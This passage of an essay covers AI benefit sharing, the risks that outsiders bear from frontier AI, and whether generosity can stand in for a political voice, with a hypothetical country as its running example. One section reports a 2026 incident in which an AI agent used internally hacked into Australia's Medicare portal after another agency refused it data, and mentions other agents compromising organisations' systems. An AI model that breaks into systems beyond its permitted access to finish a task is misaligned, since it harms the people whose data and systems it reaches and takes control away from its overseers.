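The GovAI report divides benefit sharing into three kinds, according to what the recipients get.

| What outsiders get | How it could work | Who could cut it off | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Shared data centres, cloud credits, data, training for engineers | The cloud provider, immediately; nobody can take back skills | More countries could train dangerous models or join a race |
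| Access to finished systems | Lower prices, subsidies, open-weight models | The provider, immediately, except for models that people have downloaded | Criminals or hostile states could misuse the systems |
| A share of the profits | Cash, larger aid budgets, dividends from a global fund | The company, government or fund that pays | Small, though a government could spend the money on chips or weapons |

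Resources offer outsiders the most independence, but only in combination. A data centre is of little use without reliable electricity and engineers, and the engineers may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite one count that found only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Small countries could save money by sharing resources. Xinhua reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power.

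The controller would worry about what people did with the chips. A cloud provider could check whether its customers were training a high-risk model, and future chips might have built-in limits on their use. Lomara would gain some ability to build its own AI, but only if it let a foreign power monitor the work.

Access is easier to provide, and it often suits the companies. It can be limited to particular uses. An AI that only reads chest X-rays would help Lomara's clinics but be of little use to a terrorist. Governments have subsidised such access only modestly. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved less than $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. The main drawback is that Lomara's clinics would depend on a system that its owner could switch off.

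Money is the most flexible benefit, because Lomara could spend it on AI, roads or food. But paying the government might strengthen a corrupt ruler, while paying citizens directly would let foreigners decide how to distribute a large part of the country's income. Rich countries also have a poor record of paying. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

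In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues propose combining redistribution of economic gains and transfer of technology and skills with non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It addresses the objection that sharing AI would give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them, but a controller that decided alone which capabilities were too dangerous to share could abuse that power.

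Benefit sharing can also be less generous than it looks. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state might ban exports that companies would otherwise have made, then offer to relax the ban in return for concessions. The recipient country would be making concessions for access it would have had without the ban.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point to similar disappointments in global health, where poorer countries have provided genetic material for research under international agreements but have usually failed to get the resulting products in return. They think outsiders should use what bargaining power they have, and suggest India as a leader because so many AI companies want its customers. That might work well for a few years, but India could bargain this way only while the companies needed the revenue.

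### A promise to give away windfall profits

The best-known plan for sharing profits asks AI companies to promise the money before they have it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a binding commitment to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rates work like income tax brackets, but each bracket depends on the company's profits as a share of world output:

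- nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output
- 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output
- 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent
- 50 percent on anything above 10 percent

A hypothetical company that made a profit of $3 trillion in a year when world output was $120 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total would be $370.8 billion. The table shows how the donation would grow with profits, and how much each person outside the United States would get if they shared all of it equally.

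| Annual profit | Donation | Share of profit | Per person outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% | $1 |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% | $47 |
| $15 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 24% | $467 |

At $3 trillion, Lomara would receive a little over $900 million a year. That would pay for a lot of clinics, but it would not replace the country's exports.

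The donation depends heavily on how many companies make the money. If ten companies earned $300 billion each, their total profit would still be $3 trillion, but each would owe only 1 percent of $180 billion. Their combined donation would be $18 billion, about a twentieth of what a single company earning the same total would owe. A single company could try to reduce its donation by splitting itself up, or delay its profits by spending its revenue on more computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the danger of evasion and think careful drafting could prevent some of it.

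The Windfall Clause argues that a company would sign a promise to share windfall profits because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. In its example, a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. The expected cost of the promise, in 2019, is about $650 million, 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015. Directors could defend that to shareholders as good publicity. If the chance of a windfall rises to 10 percent, the expected cost rises to $6.5 billion, and an earlier date would raise it further. Companies therefore become harder to persuade as a windfall becomes more likely and the promise more important.

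No AI company is known to have adopted the Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest with its original structure, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. That stake could be worth more than the old arrangement if OpenAI's profits are ordinary, but much less if they are extremely large. Neither arrangement gave outsiders a legal claim to any of the money.

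Governments could tax the profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But tax revenue goes to the country that collects it, whereas a company can promise money to people anywhere. Like OpenAI's charter, that promise might not survive a government takeover of the company.

### The Global Fund for AI

The UN's main proposal is much smaller. In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). If about six billion people live in those countries, the fund would amount to 50 cents per person.

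The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) explains how such a fund might work. The fund would start with the countries that have the least, where the power supply is unreliable and hardly anyone has AI training. Over two to four years, it would help them get basic computing power, a national AI strategy and enough skilled people to adapt existing models. Split equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, $3 billion would give each about $33 million. That could pay for a small national AI centre and some scholarships, a real improvement for a country that had neither.

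The fund would not make those countries serious competitors. If it spent everything on Nvidia H100 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000 of them, less than a tenth of the capacity of SpaceX's largest data centre. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 300 times the size of the proposed fund, or $150 for each of the same six billion people. Anthropic expects to earn its money back, so the comparison is a poor measure of generosity, but it suggests that the fund would leave the gap in computing power almost unchanged.

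Contributions to the fund would be voluntary. One idea in the UN report is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one, and any platform could stop donating at any time. But similar schemes have worked. A charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. An AI fund might start small and grow in the same way. In July 2026 Guterres was still preparing his recommendations for the fund.

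### Why a controller would keep paying

A controller might share benefits out of concern for outsiders, but estimates of how much weight it would give them vary enormously. It would also have selfish reasons to share, at least for a while. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) argues that the United States could share benefits in exchange for things it wants, much as the Marshall Plan rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War and gained America allies and customers.

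Justen suggests that the United States could offer countries incentives to join a coalition that regulates AI and stops dangerous models from spreading. It could also make deals to protect its own lead, for example by giving China defensive AI in return for halting its riskiest projects, or by giving Taiwan money and military protection in return for chips. With a secure lead, the United States could spend longer on safety.

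Some of these deals would require more than money. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power mostly unchanged, from power-sharing, which gives the recipient something such as the weights of the best models or a veto over their use. A country with no AI programme might settle for cheap medicine, but China would be giving up a chance to control transformative AI itself, and might fear that America would take the concession and then break its promise. Justen warns that, without a credible share of power, China might even attack American data centres while it still could.

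The United States could share its AI and still keep its edge by offering only models that were one to three generations old, slowing them down, monitoring their use or keeping them on its own computers. Each of these measures makes sharing safer for the United States. Keeping the models on its own computers also lets it cut off access at any time, so a cautious controller would tend to offer the kind of access that Lomara could least rely on.

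Whether a controller kept paying after it had become self-sufficient would depend on its motive.

Companies have a commercial reason to trade with Lomara as long as Lomarans have something to offer in return. The controller may want copper or farmland long after it has stopped wanting call centres, so countries with natural resources would keep some bargaining power, though this wouldn't help countries without them. A controller that no longer feared resistance might also take the resources instead of buying them, unless its own laws or conscience prevented it.

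A controller of transformative AI has reason to pay a country to sign a treaty if that country could otherwise host a rival laboratory or sell chips to an enemy. Once the controller can find and stop such a laboratory by itself, the signature brings it little more than good publicity. The controller may not even want a treaty. Joris de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A government with that view might pay for help with export controls, but not for a global agreement.

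**Fear of sabotage** may be the most durable of the selfish motives, because a poor country or a small group might still be able to damage a data centre or release a virus. Payments would then work partly as insurance, but they would go to whoever seemed most dangerous, and Lomara is harmless. Justen notes that countries might similarly speed up their AI programmes to be paid for slowing down. The controller could also decide that better defences and surveillance were cheaper than payments.

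**Altruism.** Concern for outsiders doesn't depend on needing them, so it could outlast the other motives. But it could also fade with a change of leader, and outsiders would have no way to revive it.

A self-sufficient controller would have little reason to pay outsiders who posed no threat, except kindness or an earlier promise it still felt bound by. The usual ways to make such promises believable include a record of keeping one's word, inspections, small reversible steps and money held by a neutral party. Justen expects these to stop working if the controller becomes so strong that it can break a promise with almost no consequences.

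Other countries may refuse a deal today because they doubt the leader will keep it once it no longer needs them. The leader would then lose the cooperation it wanted. So while it still needs something from outsiders, it has a selfish reason to give them benefits that it can't later take back.

### Who can take the benefit back

Lomara can receive the same amount this year from a gift, a contract or an ownership right, but the three differ in who can stop the payments next year.

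| What Lomara has | Who can end it | What Lomara keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A gift, such as free AI tutors | The controller, at any time and for any reason | What its pupils have learned |
| A contract, such as a treaty promising yearly payments | The controller, by breaking its word | Past payments and a legal claim that it may be unable to enforce |
| Ownership, such as shares in the controlling company | The state where the company is based, by seizing or freezing the shares | Perhaps compensation |
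| A copy, such as an open-weight model on its own computers | Only somebody willing to use force or sabotage | The model, which gradually becomes outdated |

A contract is better than a gift if a court can enforce it. A Lomaran hospital that has paid an American company for ten years of service could sue in an American court, and would have a fair chance of winning while those courts remained independent. Lomara's government would have more trouble enforcing a treaty, because no international court can make a superpower pay. The Windfall Clause would also be a contract, but people in Lomara could enforce it only if it gave them, or a trustee acting for them, the right to sue.

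Ownership is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone renewing a promise. Lomara could reduce the risk of seizure by holding some of its wealth in other countries, but this wouldn't help if one controller dominated them all.

*Democratising AI* (2023) argues that sharing AI profits can be seen as compensation, because AI models learned from text and art that people produced over centuries. Outsiders wrote much of that material, including Lomaran newspapers and folk songs that may be in a model's training data. If the argument is right, a company that pays Lomara is giving it what it is owed, not a gift. But courts don't generally recognise a nation's claim to a share of AI profits, so for now the company's obligation is only moral.

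A promise is also worth less if the controller can revoke it. Suppose the controller promises Lomara $1 billion a year forever, starting today, but after each payment there is a one in ten chance that the payments stop for good. On average, Lomara would receive $10 billion in total. It would do better to accept a single payment of $12 billion now, if it could keep the money safe, even though the yearly promise sounds more generous.

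If a single payment isn't on offer, Lomara can spend some of the yearly money on things that would survive a cut-off. It could train doctors who can work without the AI, build power stations, and store open-weight models on its own computers. These would cost more than the controller's free services and would look wasteful while those services continued. But they would make it easier for Lomara to refuse the controller's demands if it later threatened to withdraw the services.

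## What risks outsiders bear without having agreed to them

Lomara can refuse an AI service it doesn't trust, but it still bears the risks of somebody else's AI going wrong. Some of these risks threaten people in the controlling country just as much. Others fall mainly on outsiders, and a controller has less reason to reduce those because its own people would hardly notice them.

### Shared dangers and outsiders' dangers

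An AI system that escaped human control, an engineered virus or a war between two AI powers would endanger everyone. Insiders want to prevent such disasters for their own sake, which gives outsiders some protection. But a shared danger can do more harm in some places than others. At the end of 2021, for example, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

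A war could also kill mostly people who took no part in it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world, which could cause a famine that killed more than five billion people. The two countries together have fewer than half a billion people.

Coercion and sabotage would fall mainly on outsiders. A controller might attack a country's AI projects as well as threaten to cut off its AI services. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. They think fear of sabotage could restrain the great powers, but a small country has no means of hitting back. Sabotage can also spread beyond its target.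 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and also infected thousands of computers in Indonesia and India.

Outsiders may also live where a failure happens, or hear about a danger late. Both happened in 2026.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident, mainly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health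 and Welfare, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach only after a different incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's security staff then reviewed billions of training and test runs, and had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York.

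About 14 weeks had passed since the breach. OpenAI didn't know about it for nearly eight of those weeks, then knew for another four without telling anyone in Australia. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the remaining two weeks of delay. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

OpenAI explained its four-week delay by saying that it wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). That is a fair reason to keep quiet in public, since announcing a flaw before it is fixed invites attacks, but a poor reason for not telling the people who had to fix it. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. European law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of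 personal data to a regulator. Under a similar deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by about 15 August.

The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, taken passwords or kept its access. But that finding was OpenAI's own, and OpenAI also decided which incidents to disclose. It reported breaches at a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and at Victoria's health department. It left out the attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, because what the agent did there "seemed consistent with public access".

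Australia did get some redress. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and cut off live internet access in the research environments involved. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Albanese called the company constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), and his government may bring in an AI safety law in 2027.

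Australia is a rich American ally with a parliament that companies take seriously. If the agent had broken into Lomara's health ministry, the email might have sat unread for months, and a senior executive probably would not have flown in to apologise. In other cases, the public may not learn who was affected. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which it has not named.

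A common system for reporting AI incidents would help countries with less influence. On the day of Albanese's announcement, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for one at a UN Security Council meeting, along with an agreed definition of an incident. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for fast and accurate reporting. Such a rule would place little burden on developers, and outsiders could benefit from it without having any say over the AI itself.

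### The cryptography disclosure

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read private messages or forge a bank's digital signature. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography "in recent months". They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

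The public had first heard about the discoveries three days earlier, in conflicting announcements. Three American bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said the discoveries affected cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA published its own notice calling them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. In their statement, the companies said where the discoveries had come from, but not which algorithms were weak. People who owned bitcoin, for example, still couldn't tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures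 was safe.

Secrecy is much easier to justify here than in the Medicare breach, because criminals could have used the companies' methods, if published, long before most people had replaced their encryption. Replacement is slow, and Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years over their own systems, though they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The companies also argue that other laboratories could make similar discoveries, so finding the weaknesses early gives defenders a head start. The most useful advice, to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards, is already public. Those standards rest on different mathematics, and anyone can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

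But outsiders have to trust the US government with the details, and the NSA spies on foreigners as well as protecting American systems. There is no public evidence that the agency has used these weaknesses or even received the full methods. If it had the methods, it might be able to read foreign messages until the owners changed their encryption. It might also read old messages it had stored, which no later upgrade can protect.

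According to the Washington Post, the NSA secretly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company in 2017. By then someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. The tool was published, and that May hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which reached about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. British patients had no say in the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret.

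A Lomaran bank could only follow the public advice and pay for the upgrade. It had nobody to ask which of its systems to fix first.

The companies could have told trusted experts from more countries. When the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the internet's address system in 2008, engineers from many companies secretly prepared repairs and released them together. But the details leaked within two weeks of the release, and a flaw in the mathematics takes far longer to repair. Telling more governments would have been fairer but also riskier, including for the outsiders it was meant to help.

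### Why a developer would accept more risk than the world would

António Guterres complained in July 2026 that companies were running an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Consent matters practically as well as morally, because a developer that gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the danger will tend to take risks that the world as a whole would refuse.

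Suppose an American project will either succeed or cause a catastrophe that kills everybody. The catastrophe would cost each person the 40 years they have left to live. Success would be worth 20 extra good years to each American, through better medicine and greater wealth, but only one extra year to each outsider. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *B* is the number of years a person gains from success, that person comes out ahead on average when

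(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × 40, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + 40).

An American should therefore accept any risk below 20/60, or 33 percent, while an outsider should accept only a risk below 1/41, or 2.4 percent. If the actual risk is 10 percent, each American gains an average of 14 years from the project and each outsider loses an average of 3.1.

The table adds the moral weights from the evidence on how much people care about foreigners, with 23 outsiders for every American.

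| How the developer counts outsiders | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 33% |
| At 1/340 of an insider, as American aid implies | 32% |
| At 0.6 of an insider, as in the survey of 60 countries | 5.4% |
| The same as an insider | 4.3% |

The Americans in this example would die in the catastrophe too, so they aren't being reckless. They accept a higher risk than outsiders only because they would get the benefits. If success also gave every outsider 20 extra years, everyone would accept a risk of up to 33 percent. Sharing the benefits would end the disagreement by making outsiders willing to run a bigger risk, without making the project any safer.

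I made these numbers simple, and they leave out a good deal.

An 80-year-old with eight years left would accept a 71 percent risk for the same 20-year gain, so insiders would disagree among themselves. Anyone who counts future generations would accept far less risk. A developer that expects a careless rival to build the system anyway might accept more.

Competition among developers adds another problem, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several developers can start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If five developers study a project that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe enough, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 percent, even if all five care about outsiders as much as about insiders.

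### When it is acceptable to put others at risk

Putting people at risk without their consent isn't always wrong. Drivers slightly endanger every pedestrian on their route, and nobody expects them to ask each one for permission first. If everyone could veto any risk to themselves, one person could stop all traffic and most farming, building and cooking.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson addresses this problem in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He rejects giving everyone a veto over risks imposed on them, because it would bring society to a standstill. He also rejects simply adding up everyone's gains and losses, because a factory could then endanger a few neighbours whenever enough customers benefited. In his view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.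 Road traffic can pass this test because the pedestrians it endangers may also drive, and they depend on ambulances and delivery vans.

Transformative AI under one controller would have trouble passing Hansson's test. Lomarans would bear risks from the controller's AI, while the controller would bear hardly any from theirs, especially if it forbade Lomarans to build powerful systems. A fair exchange would have to give them some other benefit. In the example above, with a 10 percent risk, each outsider would need about 4.4 extra years from success to break even, instead of one. Passing the test would probably require more than that, because an arrangement that gives insiders 20 years and outsiders 4.4 is still very unequal.

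Compensation is another possibility. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who gave individual rights great weight, considered in 1974 whether people might do dangerous things as long as they compensated those they harmed. A useful precedent is a 1972 space law convention, under which a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and got 3 million. A similar treaty for AI could make the United States pay if an American company's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers in Lomara, and Lomara wouldn't have to prove negligence.

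No treaty could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed them, so payment for the worst risks would have to come in advance, which makes it another form of fair exchange. But a very poor country might accept a serious risk for a small sum, and few people would call that a free choice.

Outsiders could also have a say in the decision without each having a veto. Hansson and Hélène Hermansson suggested in 2007 that anyone judging a risk should ask who is exposed to it, who benefits and who decides. They considered it a warning sign if the people who decide also benefit from exposing others. A controller would be in that position. It could give outsiders seats on the body that approves a training run, or let their experts examine the safety evidence first. Even a right to see the evidence would help, because people can't object to a risk they don't know about.

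### Calls to wait until the world agrees

In October 2025, more than 800 scientists, technology leaders and other public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They warned of mass unemployment, lost freedom and possibly human extinction. They called for a ban on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition comes close to requiring consent, but the signers didn't specify whose. If the support of most Americans were enough, the 96 percent of people who live outside the United States would have no say.

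A broader call, signed by more than 60 organisations and individuals, followed on 29 September 2026 (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian free-expression group that signed it, published the full text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories argue that a handful of companies must not decide how much danger the public should accept. They want governments to start negotiating a binding agreement and to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI, meaning advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm.

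Their moratorium would end only when independent assessors certified models before release, companies disclosed incidents and failed tests, and executives faced civil and criminal liability for harm. Governments would also have to ban abilities that nobody can reliably control and restrict AI in critical sectors such as health and finance. These conditions would have covered much of what went wrong in Australia. But they focus on safety and accountability, so a controller could meet them without giving Lomarans a vote.

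Many people inside the industry want something milder than a worldwide halt. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government in July to help build tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary. A halt would need US support, and President Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

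One reply to these calls is that people would also die because of a delay. About 60 million people die every year, most of them in countries that would be outsiders, and superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If it could immediately prevent every death, about 0.75 percent of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. Counting only the lives of people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the cut would only need to exceed 0.075 points.

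A year of careful safety work could plausibly achieve that, so the argument is weak against a short pause. It is stronger against an open-ended one, because each further year has to reduce the risk again. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a twenty-year pause would have to reduce the risk by about 15 percentage points in total. The world might also never agree, and a moratorium that lasted until everyone consented would bring back the veto that Hansson rejects.

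A ban also binds people who did not agree to it. A Lomaran with cancer might gladly accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, and a ban would take away that chance without their consent. Outsiders might also object to the inspections needed to enforce it. Supporters can answer that a ban is easier to undo than a catastrophe. That is a good reason to wait when people are unsure, but it doesn't help anyone who dies in the meantime.

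How much a ban would harm outsiders depends on what it covers. The 2025 statement would leave today's AI in use. The 2026 call would stop the deployment and sale of frontier models, which could take useful tools away from clinics in Lomara as well as from companies in California. Its supporters could reduce that harm by exempting narrow medical systems and paying for poorer countries to use them during the moratorium.

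## Whether good treatment can make up for having no vote

Suppose none of those dangers occurs and the controller is generous. It pays every Lomaran $35,000 a year, cures most of their diseases and keeps the peace, but no Lomaran has any influence over it. One year its council closes Lomara's fishing grounds so that the stocks can recover, and pays each fisherman three times what he used to earn. The science is sound and the money arrives on time. A fisherman who objects can't go to court or vote anyone out, and the council will never need his support. He is richer and healthier than before, so it isn't obvious what he has to complain about.

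### Who has a claim to a say

He could complain that the council made a decision about his life without him. Under the all-affected principle, as Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe it, anyone whom a collective decision affects should be able to influence it. Applied to the controller, the argument is:

1. People should have a say in collective decisions that significantly affect their interests.
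2. The controller's decisions significantly affect the interests of nearly every outsider.
3. Nearly every outsider should therefore have a say in those decisions.

Generosity is no defence here, because making people rich affects them as surely as making them poor. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) similarly protests that poorer countries supply AI's labour, minerals and energy "without the voice and power to shape and benefit" from it. A generous controller would share the benefits, but these countries would still have no say in shaping AI.

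The political philosopher Robert Goodin is the principle's best-known defender. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he asks why electorates are territorial. Neighbours have good reason to make rules together because they deal with each other often, on many matters and with serious consequences, and can be fairly sure this will continue. But distance was only ever a rough guide to whether people have such dealings, and states can now greatly affect people on other continents. Goodin would add a higher tier of government and give everyone affected a vote in it. It would have authority only over matters that cross borders, so Lomara would still decide domestic matters such as its school timetable.

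The main objection to giving everyone affected by a decision a vote on it is that this includes far too many people. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everybody in the world. Robert Nozick had already mocked the basic idea in 1974 with the example of a woman who receives proposals from four men. Her choice changes all their lives, but none of the men should get a vote on it. Goodin can answer that some matters are private and nobody should settle them by voting.

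Unequal stakes are harder to deal with. If people deserve a say because a decision affects them, those it affects most should perhaps have more votes, but people would then exaggerate their stakes to get more. Goodin prefers to give each person one vote in a body that handles enough issues for everyone's stakes to roughly balance out. A body that governed only AI might not meet that condition. Lomara's clinics run on the controller's systems, so Lomarans would have more at stake in almost every vote than people in a country with its own AI.

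Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, relies on a narrower idea, often called the all-subjected principle, which covers only people whom a political power coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, applies it to borders:

1. A state may coerce people legitimately only if they can take part, as free equals, in deciding how it uses that power.
2. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
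3. Foreigners should therefore have a part in deciding on border controls.

Abizadeh thinks coercion always invades a person's autonomy, even if it leaves plenty of good options, because it puts one person under another's will. He also thinks democratic legitimacy requires actual participation, so even perfectly just laws would lack it if they were "the edicts of an enlightened autocrat". The generous controller's rules fit that description.

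If the controller's patrol boats keep the fisherman in port, it coerces him and owes him a say. If it threatens to destroy any large data centre that Lomarans build, it coerces all of them, including those who never wanted one. But a controller that gave Lomarans money and never forbade them anything would owe them no say under this principle.

David Miller objected that border guards prevent people from doing one thing, whereas coercion forces them to do something in particular. A ban on building superintelligence would likewise leave Lomarans free to do almost anything else. Abizadeh can reply that a threat of force is coercive however many options remain. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* accepts that coercion needs democratic approval, but only from people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. That might exclude a traveller whom one country turns away, but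 not Lomarans living under a permanent worldwide ban that they never accepted. The argument for democratic approval therefore works better against a monopoly on superintelligence than against ordinary borders.

The two principles differ on people whom a controller harms without coercing. In the early twentieth century, taxes on natural nitrate, used in fertiliser and explosives, provided about half of the Chilean government's revenue. German chemists then learned to make a substitute from air, and by the 1930s the Chilean industry had collapsed. A controller's AI could do the same to a copper exporter by designing a cheaper substitute. The exporter would have a claim to a say under Goodin's principle but not under Abizadeh's.

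Giving Chileans a vote on whether Germany developed synthetic fertiliser seems wrong, since farmers everywhere gained from cheaper fertiliser. But it also seems wrong that a country could lose its livelihood and have no claim on anyone. Compensation fits this case better than a vote. Goodin's 2007 article treats international law as a fallback where giving everyone a vote is impossible. The case for giving affected countries a say is stronger if AI undercuts every industry at once. Chile could turn to copper after nitrate, but a country whose industries were all undercut might have no alternative.

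### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, would base the fisherman's complaint on the power the council holds over him, however it uses that power. In an interview with Persuasion, he takes from Roman thought the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may spend every day as he pleases, but only because the master lets him.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as an agent's power to interfere more or less at will in someone else's choices. It is clearly objectionable when those choices are basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A Lomaran journalist with a story that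 would embarrass the council has good reason to fear the council and defer to it, even if it has never punished anyone.

Pettit defines interference as removing someone's option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these. A controller that could only stop sending gifts might therefore not dominate anyone. But once few doctors in Lomara can work without the controller's free system, the controller can take away most Lomarans' only chance of treatment by switching the system off, so its gifts have led to domination even though nobody's intentions have changed.

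| What the controller does | Say owed because it affects Lomara? | Say owed because it coerces Lomara? | Does it dominate Lomara? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats Lomarans well but threatens force against any rival AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treats Lomarans well and threatens nobody, but could cut off their medicine at will | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undercuts Lomara's exports and has no other power over it | Yes | No | No |

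A controller could make its power less arbitrary without holding elections, by letting people leave and applying the same published rules to everyone. In Pettit's view, it could still choose whatever rules it liked. He thinks people need to control that choice too, through elections and the freedom to challenge decisions in court, in the press and through protest. Someone who loses should then have good reason to blame bad luck rather than the rulers' ill will or indifference. Someone without that control can't tell which it was.

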